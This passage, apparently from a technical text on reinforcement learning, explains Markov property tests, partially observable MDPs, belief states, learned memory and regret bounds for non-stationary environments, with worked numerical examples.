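1. Train one model to predict the next state from the current state and action. Train a second to reconstruct the previous state and action from the current ones.
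2. On data that the models have not seen, multiply the errors of the first model by the matching errors of the second, and average the products.
3. Repeat this for many random sine and cosine transformations of the variables, so that the test covers whole distributions and not only averages. Repeat it also for longer gaps between past and future.
4. Compare the largest result with what chance alone would produce, and reject the Markov property if it is too large.

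If the Markov property holds, the first model's errors are unrelated to the earlier past, and the products average about zero. If the two models' errors are related, the past contains information about the future that the current state lacks. Multiplying the errors also makes the test less sensitive to imperfect models, because under the Markov property the expected product is zero if either model is correct. The proof assumes that a fixed policy chose the recorded actions using only the current state, which may not be true when people made the decisions.

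The test can also help choose how much history to keep in the state. One starts with the current measurements, adds one earlier step at a time, and stops as soon as the test no longer rejects the Markov property. Shi and colleagues did this with eight weeks of records from six patients with type 1 diabetes. The measurements were hourly blood glucose, carbohydrates and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. For each state, they computed a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the Markov property holds. The p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068 with one, two, three and four hours in the state. The researchers had set the threshold at 0.01, so they stopped at four hours.

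They then trained policies with one to ten hours of history on three patients at a time and estimated each policy's value from the records of the other three. Four hours scored best, at −52.6, followed closely by eight hours, at −54.9, while one hour was by far the worst, at −90.8. The evidence that one hour is too little is therefore much stronger than the evidence that four is exactly right. A threshold of 0.1 would have added a fifth hour, and a test on six patients can miss a dependence that a larger study would find. None of these policies was used to treat patients.

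For some problems, no fixed number of past steps is enough to make the state Markov. Shi and colleagues also tried the test on a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening one. Each time it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7. Every sound is evidence of where the tiger is, so dropping any of them loses information. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost every setting, with windows of up to ten steps. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, false rejections fell to about the expected rate. Repeated rejection is therefore a sign of hidden state, which calls for a running estimate of what the agent cannot see. It does not prove that a simpler policy would lose reward, because the test checks for the full Markov property,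 and a state without that property can still be enough if the histories it groups together share the same Q-values.

The test answers yes or no. Mysore proposed a Markov Violation Score between 0 and 1 that is meant to measure the size of the problem:

1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The score uses only what the forest gets wrong.
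2. Two linear models try to predict these errors. One uses the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous pairs. Both learn from the first 70% of the data.
3. On the remaining 30%, the score is the fraction by which the extra history reduces the squared error. If the error falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the score is 0.25. If history does not help, the score is 0.

To test whether the score tracks real violations, Mysore paired six simulated control tasks with up to three RL algorithms each, for 16 pairs in total. Each pair was run at six noise levels with ten random seeds per level, for 960 runs. At each step the noise was α times its previous value plus a fresh random term, with α between 0 and 0.9. With a higher α, earlier observations contain more information about the current noise.

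In the first part of the study, the policies learned from clean observations, and Mysore added noise to the recordings afterwards. The score should have risen with α, but it did so in only 7 of the 16 pairs, most clearly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the rank correlation reached 0.78. The score fell in 8 pairs and showed no clear trend in one. On the same kind of data, the score from one older method rose in only 3 pairs, and the score from another rose in none.

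In the second part, the agents had to learn with the noise present. Reward was significantly lower at α = 0.9 than at α = 0 in 13 of the 16 pairs, and one HalfCheetah agent's reward dropped from 8,920 to −42. A higher α also makes the noise stronger, with a long-run variance about 5.3 times as large at α = 0.9 as at α = 0, so the broken Markov property does not explain all of these losses. Mysore acknowledges this and leaves a comparison at equal variance to future work.

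The 8 falling scores are a serious weakness because the score was lowest where the violation was supposed to be greatest. On Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a rod upright, one agent's reward fell from −166 to −1,191 under the strongest noise, while the score fell as α rose. Mysore's explanation is that in tasks with few observed variables, the random forest learns the pattern of the noise itself, so the second stage has nothing left to find. The results only partly fit this explanation, since the score rose on CartPole, which has four variables, and fell for one of the algorithms on Walker2d, which has 17. Another possible reason is that the starting point, α = 0, was not Markov either. Even when the noise at each step is independent, several noisy readings together give a better estimate of the true state than one, so history already helps there.

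The result also depends on which policy collected the data. In the CartPole experiment with hidden velocities, the score was 0.42 on recordings of a trained policy and 0.002 on recordings of random actions. A check with random actions before training would therefore have missed the problem, and the policy trained on those observations would have earned a reward 91% below the maximum. Training one policy with past observations and one without, then comparing their rewards, measures the loss directly but requires a second training run.

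## Hidden state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment is an ordinary MDP, but the agent receives only incomplete or noisy observations of the state. The definition includes the MDP's states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, plus a set of possible observations and the probability O(o | s) of seeing observation o in state s. An MDP is the special case in which the observation always identifies the state.

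The states of a POMDP have the Markov property, but its observations usually lack it. If the operator cannot open the machine, a Good machine and a Worn one may look the same, and yesterday's events would help to tell them apart. The simplest response is to treat each observation as if it were the state. The agent then has a memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation and can perform far worse than one might expect.

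### Two rooms that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed this with two states, two actions and a single observation. Picture the states as a west room and an east room that look identical. Going east from the west room, or west from the east room, takes the agent into the other room and earns 1. Walking into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is and costs 1. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

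| Policy | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| See the room and go to the other one | 1 at every step | 10 |
| Always go in the same direction | At best 1 once, then −1 for ever | At most −8 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Alternate between east and west | At worst −1 once, then 1 for ever | At least 8 |

With only one observation, a deterministic memoryless policy must always go in the same direction. Confusing the two states therefore lowers the return by at least 18. If the rewards were R and −R, the loss would be at least 18R, so it has no upper limit. Singh and colleagues concluded that one cannot rely on RL algorithms to get only slightly worse when the Markov property fails slightly.

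The coin does better than any deterministic memoryless policy, which cannot happen in an MDP. The reason is that going east has no single Q-value in the two rooms. It is right in one and wrong in the other, and the policy itself determines how often the agent is in each. An agent that goes east with probability p ends up in the east room a share p of the time, and its average reward per step is

−(2p − 1)²

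This is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 0. The coin keeps the agent from spending all its time in the room where its usual action is wrong.

Alternating does better still, because the last action determines the room. After going east, the agent is in the east room wherever it started. The agent can therefore earn 1 at every step after the first if it remembers its last action or has a clock that distinguishes odd steps from even ones. In an MDP with no fixed end, by contrast, knowing the time step doesn't help in choosing an action.

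An MDP also has a policy that is best from every state, but a POMDP may have no memoryless policy that is. Suppose two states look alike, and action A earns 100 in one and loses 100 in the other, while B does the reverse. Making A more likely raises the value of situations that lead to the first state and lowers the value of those that lead to the second. Singh and colleagues therefore recommended comparing policies by their average reward per step. Weighting each observation's discounted value by how often the observation occurs under the policy, then summing, gives the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so both measures rank policies in the same order.

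### Learning when to be random

An algorithm can search for a good random policy directly. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proposed one that repeats two steps:

1. Follow the current policy for a while. For each pair of observation and action, average the rewards that came afterwards, measured against the policy's overall average.
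2. For each observation, slightly raise the probability of the action with the best result.

They proved that a small enough change of this kind increases the average reward until the policy reaches a local maximum, which may not be the best policy.

Williams and Singh (1998) tested a variant on four problems in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. In the two rooms, the agent's probabilities started at 0.1 and 0.9 and moved close to one half. In another problem, the agent assigned jobs to three servers, each fastest at one type of job, and saw only the type of the next job, not the queues. Sending every job to its fastest server placed 87% of jobs, and the rest found a full queue. The learned policy placed 95%. Half of all jobs were of type 1, so the policy spread the load by sending about a quarter of these to the server for type 3, the rarest type.

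Random choice does not replace memory, though. In a small grid world where the agent could see only the nearest walls and whether it had reached a goal or a penalty square, the learned random policy earned a reward of 0.047 per step, compared with 0.024 for the best deterministic policy without memory and 0.12 for a method with memory. Randomness made up about a quarter of the difference between the deterministic policy and the method with memory.

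### What one-step updates learn

TD(0) estimates the value of a fixed policy. After each step, it moves the estimate V(o) for the current observation part of the way towards r + γV(o′), where r is the reward and o′ the next observation. Singh and colleagues proved that TD(0) still converges in a POMDP under suitable conditions, but often to the wrong values.

They illustrated this with an example from Richard Sutton, which one can picture as a red door and a blue door. The agent goes through each half the time, and both lead to corridors that look the same. Each corridor ends the episode, with a reward of 2 behind the red door and 0 behind the blue door. With γ = 0.9, the red door is worth 1.8 and the blue door 0. Because the corridors look the same, TD(0) gives both a value of 1, the average of 2 and 0. Neither door gives an immediate reward, so TD(0) values both doors at 0.9.

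A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends, then averages the total discounted rewards that followed each observation. This gives 1.8 for the red door and 0 for the blue one. A policy's value is defined as an expected total, and that definition does not depend on the Markov property, so an average of observed totals does not either. The property is needed only to replace everything after the next step with a stored estimate. However, Monte Carlo estimates require waiting for the rewards, vary more between episodes, and still describe only the policy that produced the data.

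Intermediate methods, called TD(λ), mix the two kinds of target. With λ = 0.5, the estimated values of the doors are 1.35 and 0.45, which are in the right order but inaccurate.

In an MDP, Q-learning finds the same table however the agent explores, provided it tries everything often enough. Hidden state removes this advantage. If the agent explores with a fixed random policy, Singh and colleagues showed that the table converges to the solution of

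Q(o, a) = Σ P(s | o) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o′ | s, a) max_b Q(o′, b) ]

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over next observations. P(s | o) is the share of visits to observation o in which the hidden state is s, and it depends on the exploration policy.

In the two-room example, an agent that explores by going east nine times out of ten is in the east room 90% of the time. Going west therefore earns an average of 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1), and Q-learning treats this average as a reward the agent could collect at every step. The table gives west a value of 8 and east a value of 6.4, but always going west is worth between −10 and −8. If the agent had explored by going west nine times out of ten, the two values in the table would have been swapped.

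An agent that follows its table, except when it occasionally experiments, can't settle on either direction. Whichever direction it prefers, it soon spends most of its time in the room where that direction is wrong, and further updates shift its preference to the other direction.

### Convergence without the Markov property

Later work separated whether Q-learning converges from what the learned values mean. For convergence, *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control Under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* requires only that long-run averages of the data settle down, that every pair of label and action keeps occurring with positive frequency, and that the learning rate for each pair falls in step with the number of visits to it. The label can be the latest observation, a short window of observations or any other finite summary.

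The limit is the table of optimal Q-values for an artificial MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are the long-run averages in the data. Watkins and Dayan's proof used a similar artificial process, but here each label stands for a mixture of situations, and the mixture depends on how the agent explored.

How far the artificial MDP is from the truth depends on what the label leaves out. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, compared the agent's summary with the full history as predictors of the next observation. If the two predictions never differ by more than ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned Q-values differ from the optimal ones for the full history by at most

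ε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.9 this is 100ε, so a prediction error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 in values that can reach 10. The bound suggests training a memory to predict the next observation and then giving its output to a Q-learner. Chandak and colleagues built such an agent. The condition is strict, however, because it must hold for every possible history. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control* objects to worst-case conditions of this kind because in many POMDPs a summary is accurate only on average.

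RL programs often give the agent extra reward for acting randomly. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, proved that Q-learning with such a bonus also converges, to a limit that again depends on how the agent explored. The resulting policy is random, which can be an advantage when the state is hidden. With a standard bonus of weight 1, the agent that explored mostly by going east would learn to go west with probability 0.83 instead of 1, and would lose 0.44 per step in the two rooms instead of 1.

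The same paper covers policies that repeat a cycle, with a separate table for each step of the cycle. If the agent mostly went east on even steps and west on odd ones while exploring, two tables would be enough for it to learn to alternate. If it explored the same way on every step, both tables would contain the same error as a single table.

*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) extends the analysis from tables to linear function approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of features. TD(0) converges if, among other conditions, the influence of the past fades fast enough. It converges to the estimates it would have learned from an ordinary MDP with the same long-run behaviour.

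Q-learning with linear features may fail to converge, but that is already true in an MDP. Kara lists three exceptions:

1. The rewards and transitions of the artificial MDP are exactly linear in the features.
2. The exploration policy covers the features thoroughly enough compared with the policy that the table recommends. With γ close to 1, the two policies have to be similar.
3. The features divide the observations into separate groups, which turns the method back into a table.

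Kara also gives a loose bound on the error of TD(0). With γ = 0.9 and four groups that occur equally often, the error for the artificial MDP is at most 45 times the smallest error any choice of weights could achieve. So in both tables and linear methods, losing the Markov property harms convergence less than it harms the meaning of what the agent learns.

### The belief state

The full repair is to replace the hidden state with the belief state, a list of the probabilities of all the states given everything the agent has seen and done. If the belief is b, the agent takes action a and then sees o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

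b′(s′) = O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over the possible previous states s. The denominator is the total probability of seeing o, and it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the operator cannot see the wear and learns the machine's earnings only at the end of the month. But each morning the machine rattles with probability 0.8 if it is Worn and 0.05 if it is Good. Yesterday it was certainly Good, and the operator ran it. This morning it rattles.

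1. Before the rattle, the probability of Worn is 0.2 and that of Good is 0.8.
2. The probability of Worn together with a rattle is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. For Good it is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04.
3. The total probability of a rattle is 0.20, so the new probability of Worn is 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8.

A quiet morning would have lowered it to 0.04 / 0.80, or 0.05.

The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so it has the Markov property. A planner can treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully visible MDP, and an optimal policy needs only the current belief. For this machine, the best response to a rattle depends on the belief. The optimal policy is to repair after a rattle, except on the morning after a repair, when the operator knows that the machine is Good and the rattle must be a false alarm.

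This policy is worth about 81.0 from the morning after a repair, compared with 84.7 for an operator who can see the wear. Repairing at every rattle, without remembering the last repair, is worth about 80.0. Hidden state reduces the value only slightly here and memory adds little, whereas in the two rooms memory raises the value from 0 to about 9. The size of the loss thus depends on how often the hidden states require different actions and how much reward a wrong action loses, as well as on whether the Markov property holds.

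Updating the belief state requires the transition and observation probabilities. A reinforcement learner does not know these, which is why, according to Sinha and colleagues, the conversion does not work directly for RL. There are also infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two states, and Jaakkola and colleagues considered planning over them infeasible except in small problems.

### How hard the general problem is

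A plan for a POMDP has to give an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two actions and two observations, a ten-step plan contains 1,023 choices, so there are 2¹⁰²³ plans, or about 10³⁰⁸. Good algorithms avoid checking them one by one, but complexity theory shows that there are limits to how much computation they can avoid.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal plan over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the state is partly hidden. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. The same problem for an MDP is solvable in polynomial time.

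Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy achieves more than a given value. Discounting still makes it possible to approximate a solution. At γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 per step that arrive after the first 66 steps add up to less than 0.01 after discounting, so a planner can ignore them, although it still has to solve a 66-step problem.

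Finding the best policy is still hard when the search is restricted to memoryless policies. Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, and Vlassis, Littman and Barber extended the result to stochastic ones in 2012. This is consistent with the method of Jaakkola and colleagues, which guarantees only a local maximum.

These results assume that the planner knows the probabilities. An agent that has to learn them faces a further obstacle, as a combination lock shows. The lock has 12 positions with ten digits each, opens only if every digit is right, and gives no sign of a mistake before the end. It has only two hidden states per position, "right so far" and "already wrong", but a learner has to try half of the 10¹² combinations on average, which at one per second would take about 16,000 years. If the learner could see the hidden state, it could find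 the digits one at a time in at most 120 attempts.

These are all worst-case results. They show that no method works well on every POMDP, but large classes of POMDPs could still be much easier.

### Problems in which observations are informative

The lock is hard because its observations give no information about the hidden state. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), Liu, Chung, Szepesvári and Jin defined a class of problems, weakly revealing POMDPs, that excludes such cases. In its simplest form, the definition requires that different probabilities over the hidden states always produce different probabilities over the observations.

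To measure how well observations distinguish the hidden states, write the observation probabilities as a matrix with one column per state and take its smallest singular value, α. If two states have the same observation probabilities, α is 0. For the machine and its rattle, the columns are (0.05, 0.95) and (0.8, 0.2), and α is about 0.73. A more general version of the condition uses several observations in a row, so a single observation need not reveal much.

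The algorithm applies the optimism of UCRL2 to models with hidden states, keeping those that fit the data almost as well as the best one. The number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions, observations and steps, and with 1/α. This result doesn't limit the amount of computation, because in every round the algorithm has to solve the hard planning problem of finding the optimal policy for a POMDP.

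Problems in which old information soon stops mattering are also easier. Researchers call this property filter stability, because the belief update is also known as a filter. For example, one operator may be sure that the machine is Good while another gives Worn a probability of 0.5. If both run it and hear no rattle for three mornings, the first operator's probability of Worn becomes 0.066 and the second's becomes 0.081, so the difference shrinks from 0.5 to less than 0.02. An agent that remembered only those three mornings would have almost the same belief as one that remembered everything.

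In such problems a window of recent observations and actions can replace the belief. Kara's bounds make this precise. If two beliefs that start from different priors differ on average by at most L after N steps of shared experience, cutting the memory off at N steps changes the value of a policy by at most

L × c / (1 − γ)²

where c is the largest possible cost or reward of a step. L becomes smaller as the window gets longer, exponentially fast in some problems. When there are finitely many observations, a policy that Q-learning finds from the window loses at most twice this amount. The agent needs no model, only enough data to fill a table that grows exponentially with the length of the window.

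A window of recent observations fails when the agent needs a clue it saw much earlier. In the T-maze, a standard test, a signal at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a corridor, and nothing along the corridor repeats it. If the window is shorter than the corridor, it no longer contains the signal when the agent must turn, so the agent does no better than one with no memory.

### Memory that the agent learns

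In large problems, a neural network usually summarises the history. A recurrent network updates a fixed-size list of numbers after every observation, much as Bayes' rule updates a belief, but it doesn't need to be given any probabilities. A transformer takes a fixed number of past observations as input and learns which to use.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three learning agents, two with recurrent networks and one with a transformer, on mazes, games and simulated robots. All three did better than agents without memory and worse than agents that received more information about the state. In the game Battleship, the stronger comparison was instead a policy computed from beliefs about the hidden state, which used only information available to the learners. At least in that game,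 then, the agents' learned memories did not make full use of the observations.

Tao and colleagues also found that older benchmarks can mislead. In simulated robot tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state often beat memoryless agents that saw all of it. A recurrent agent may score well on these tasks because its network was easier to train or better at representing a policy, not because it worked out the hidden state.

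*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of hiding state from the effect of adding memory. It uses pairs of video games, one with the full state visible and one with part of it hidden, and trains agents with seven types of memory on both. Two recurrent designs, Gated Delta Nets and MinGRU, scored almost the same with hidden state, 0.469 and 0.471. Hiding the state lowered scores by 0.090 less with Gated Delta Nets than with MinGRU, but adding Gated Delta Nets to an agent lowered its score in the fully visible games by 0.091 more than adding MinGRU did. On average, every type of memory lowered scores in the fully visible games.

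One possible reason is that the networks gave weight to irrelevant history. In the fully visible games only the current screen matters, yet the agents' value estimates depended substantially on screens from the first two thirds of the episode. This also made the agents fragile, because noise in a single past screen stayed in memory and could change their actions long afterwards. A memory network may therefore contain the missing information and still be an unreliable substitute for the state.

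*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes transformers' impact on RL as more modest than their impact on supervised learning. It attributes this to their lack of a recurrent state and to the computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the history's length. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that transformers remember well but do not correctly assign credit to past actions. A better memory can solve the problem of remembering a clue, but not the problem of learning which earlier action earned a reward.

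The memory may need little or no training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, kept the recurrent part of the network at its random initial values and trained only the layers that process and read its output. The recurrent part was either a linear recurrent unit (LRU) or a gated recurrent unit (GRU).

| Test | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
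|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall of one clue, in steps | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| 18 memory tasks, average score | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Simulated robots with positions or velocities hidden | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Four video games played from the screen | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

A random network can work because it mixes past observations into its memory in a fixed way, and the trained layers can learn to extract what they need from it. When Wang, He and Jin also froze the layers that process the output of each recurrent unit, the LRU's score on the 18 memory tasks fell from 0.464 to 0.392. For these tasks, learning to use the memory seems to matter more than learning what to store. This may not be true for other tasks, since they cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at tasks that involved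 counting.

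## Transitions and rewards that change over time

An MDP is stationary if its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and average rewards R(s, a) are the same at every time step. If they are not, each needs a date, as in Pₜ and Rₜ. Changes that respond to the agent's own policy raise separate problems. Other changes happen whatever the agent does, and there are four kinds:

1. The change follows a known schedule. A Good machine might earn 10 on weekdays and 3 at weekends. The day of the week then belongs in the state, which turns two states into 14, and the guarantees for a stationary MDP apply again. For a learner, the schedule also has to repeat, because a calendar date never comes back.

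2. The environment switches between hidden modes. A market might alternate between booms and slumps that nobody announces. The mode is a hidden state, so this is a POMDP, and what the agent learned in one boom is useful in the next.

3. The rules drift unpredictably. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, give the example of a firm that launches one phone model after another and has to decide how many to stock. Demand for each model resembles demand for the last but is not the same, so old sales records gradually lose their value.

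4. An adversary chooses the changes. A rival or an attacker may pick whatever rules hurt the agent most, and past data may then be no guide to the future.

### Measuring the loss and the change

When the rules change, the best fixed policy may be too low a standard. Suppose the machine earns its usual amounts in a boom, but in a slump a Good machine earns only 4 a day, the same as a Worn one. Repairing the machine whenever it is Worn earns about 8.3 a day in a boom and 3.3 in a slump, while never repairing it earns 4 a day in both. Over 1,000 days of boom followed by 1,000 days of slump, the best fixed policy is to keep repairing, which earns about 11,667 in total. An operator who stopped repairing when the slump began would earn about 12,333.

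Dynamic regret uses the higher total as its standard. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the expected value of

(ρ∗₁ − r₁) + (ρ∗₂ − r₂) + … + (ρ∗_T − r_T)

where ρ∗ₜ is the highest average reward per step that any policy could achieve if the rules of time t lasted for ever. An operator who always repairs has no regret compared with the best fixed policy, but a dynamic regret of about 667. Mao and colleagues study an agent that starts again every H steps, and they compare it in each episode with the best policy for that episode.

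The amount of change needs a measure too. The variation budget Δ is a limit on this total over the whole run:

Σₜ [ max |Rₜ₊₁(s, a) − Rₜ(s, a)| + max Σ |Pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a)| ]

Each maximum is over all states and actions, the inner sum is over next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the machine's earnings are divided by 10 to fit this range, a slump uses 0.6 of the budget whether it arrives overnight or over a year. A rise in the chance of wearing out from 0.2 to 0.3 uses 0.2, because the chance of staying Good also falls by 0.1 and the sum counts both changes.

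The budget counts predictable changes the same as unpredictable ones. The weekend discount uses about 73 of it a year, even though adding the day of the week to the state removes the problem.

### Why regret grows faster

Ignoring constants and the numbers of states and actions, a good learner's regret over T steps grows like √T in a stationary MDP. Under drift, the best achievable order is T^(2/3), because the learner has to keep discarding its data and starting again.

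1. In each stretch of L steps, the learner pays the ordinary regret of √L. There are T/L stretches, so this adds up to T/√L.
2. The rules also change during a stretch, which makes its early data misleading. The cost per step is at most about the amount of change in that stretch. Over all stretches, this adds up to LΔ.
3. A larger L lowers the cost of learning and raises the cost of stale data. The two are equal when L = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and each is then Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

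With a million steps and a budget of 1, the learner should start over every 10,000 steps. It then loses about 100 in reward to learning in each of the 100 stretches, plus about 10,000 to stale data across all of them.

No better use of old data can improve on this order in the worst case. Mao and colleagues' proof also divides time into segments, but here the environment switches to a new MDP at the start of each one. The MDP then stays fixed for L steps, and nothing learned in one segment helps in the next. The best action is better than the others by only about 1/√L, which is too little to identify it reliably in L steps, so the learner loses about √L in reward per segment. Each change of MDP uses only about 1/√L from the budget Δ, so the budget allows about Δ√L segments. These fill the whole run when L is again (T/Δ)^(2/3).

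With the other quantities put back, the theorem states that for any algorithm there is a changing MDP on which its dynamic regret is at least a constant times

(S · A · Δ)^(1/3) · (H · T)^(2/3)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Δ is the variation budget, H is the number of steps in an episode, and T is the total number of steps. Multiplying the variation budget by eight doubles the bound.

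Ignoring everything except T, the growth rates compare as follows:

| Order of regret | After a million steps | Average loss per step | Extra steps for a tenfold lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100 times as many |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 times as many |
| T^(3/4) | 31,623 | 0.03 | 10,000 times as many |
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 | No number is enough |

These rates assume that the budget stays the same as the run gets longer. If the rules change by c per step on average, Δ is cT, and Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) becomes c^(1/3) · T. The regret is then proportional to time, so the average loss never shrinks. A change of 0.001 per step gives an average loss of the order of 0.1 per step. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, also concluded that regret is proportional to time under constant change, for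 MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. These are worst-case results, and some problems are far easier, such as the weekend discount, which also changes the rules at a constant rate.

### Restarting on a schedule

Mao and colleagues turned the argument about stretches into an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB:

1. Divide the run into epochs of equal length.
2. At the start of each epoch, erase the table and set every Q-value to the highest total still possible in the episode.
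3. In each state, take the action with the highest entry. Actions that the agent has rarely tried keep high entries, so it soon tries them.
4. After a batch of visits to a state-action pair, calculate a new entry from that batch alone, and add a bonus for uncertainty that is smaller for larger batches. Keep the old entry if it is lower.

More epochs mean fresher data but more time spent learning. With 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a million steps in all, the recommended number of epochs is about 6 for a variation budget of 1 and about 23 for a budget of 8, ignoring constants. Regret is then within a factor of H^(1/3) of the lower bound, where H is the episode length, ignoring constants and logarithms.

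The formula requires Δ, which is rarely known. Mao and colleagues' second algorithm divides the run into phases, tries different numbers of epochs, and increasingly chooses the numbers that have produced the most reward. This experimentation adds regret of order (HT)^(3/4), which can be larger than the rest of the regret.

They tested the scheduled version on a simulated combination lock designed to make exploration difficult. When the lock changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as a learner that restarted but explored only by occasional random actions. On this task, restarting was of little use without good exploration. Zhou and colleagues' method, which also combines restarts with optimism, earned almost the same reward, but RestartQ-UCB needed only 0.18% of its computing time. Part of that gap arose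 because Zhou and colleagues' method was built for compact features but had to use a separate feature for every state-action pair in this test.

### Sliding windows and why a plain one can fail

A restart discards recent data along with old data, while a sliding window always keeps the most recent W steps. Averaging over such a window works well in problems with a single state. Cheung and colleagues showed how the obvious extension to MDPs, running UCRL2 (the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues) on only the last W steps, can go wrong.

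Their example has two states, which one can picture as a west room and an east room with two buttons in each. At any time, one button opens the door to the other room and the other button does nothing. Button 2 works for the first 100 steps, button 1 for the next 100, and so on. An agent with a window of 400 steps starts in the west room:

1. It presses button 1 for 100 steps, and nothing happens. At step 101 the buttons have swapped roles, so the door opens and the agent goes east.
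2. It presses button 2 there for 99 steps, and nothing happens.
3. The buttons swap again, but the agent also switches to button 1. Nothing happens for 100 steps. At step 301, after another swap, the door opens and the agent goes west.
4. It presses button 2 there for 99 steps, and nothing happens.

One press of the right button would have opened the door at any moment, so the true diameter is always 1. But in the agent's records for each room, one button opened the door once in 101 attempts and the other never did in 99, so the estimated diameter is 101. This estimate grows in proportion to the window length W, although three swaps are enough to produce it for any W. UCRL2's usual allowance for sampling error does not solve the problem, because even the most favourable model within it has a diameter that grows at least as fast as √(W / log W). UCRL2's regret bounds are proportional to the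 diameter, so the guarantee becomes very weak.

The remedy is to make the agent more optimistic than the data justify. UCRL2 considers all transition probabilities within a certain distance of the observed frequencies. Cheung and colleagues increase this distance by η, a technique they call confidence widening. If η is 0.2, the planner may assume that a button opens the door with a probability 0.1 higher than otherwise allowed, so in the most favourable model the other room is at most ten steps away.

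This optimism costs the agent up to about Dη per step, where D is the largest true diameter. The true rules may still lie outside the widened set, but only if they have changed considerably within the window. Each time this happens it uses part of the variation budget, so it cannot happen often. The dynamic regret is of order

D · (Δ + 1)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4)

A version that tries different values of W and η in successive blocks achieves the same order without knowing Δ. The growth rate is worse than for scheduled restarts, but the two bounds cover different settings, since Cheung and colleagues' agent runs continuously, without new episodes to return it to a starting state. Mao and colleagues used Q-learning, which never estimates the transition probabilities, partly because of the button example.

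### Testing for a change

If changes are rare and large, an agent can look for them instead of restarting on a schedule. A classic method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose the operator fears that the chance of a Good machine wearing out has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. After each day of running a Good machine, the operator updates a score:

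1. If the machine wore out, add ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it did not, add ln(0.5/0.8), or about −0.47.
2. If the score is below zero, set it to zero.
3. If it passes a threshold, such as 5, conclude that the chance has changed.

Before the change, the score falls by an average of 0.19 a day, not counting resets. Afterwards it rises by an average of 0.22 a day, so with a threshold of 5 the alarm comes roughly 22 days after the change. If nothing changes, false alarms are on average at least e⁵ (about 148) days apart. Raising the threshold to 8 lengthens the delay to about 36 days, but it also increases the minimum average time between false alarms to about 2,980 days.

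Small changes take much longer to detect. A test designed for a rise from 0.2 to 0.25, with a threshold of 5, needs roughly 680 days. The worst case for regret involves the same difficulty, since its MDPs differ by too little to detect before the next change.

A test also cannot detect a change in something the agent no longer tries. In a slump, the operator rightly stops repairing and keeps running a Worn machine for 4 a day. When the boom returns, a Good machine earns 10 again, but a Worn one still earns 4, so the operator sees no change.

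In 2021, Wei and Luo published a method that handles both problems and does not need to know how much the rules change. It works with any of a broad class of algorithms designed for stationary problems, provided that the algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the reward it can achieve:

1. Start a long run of the algorithm. At random times, start shorter runs of various lengths, with short runs more frequent than long ones.
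2. Let the shortest active run choose the actions, and pause the others. Since a new run has no old data, it explores again.
3. If a completed run earned clearly more than the earlier estimates allowed, conclude that something has improved. If the agent earns clearly less than its estimates predicted, conclude that something has become worse.
4. In either case, discard all the runs and start again.

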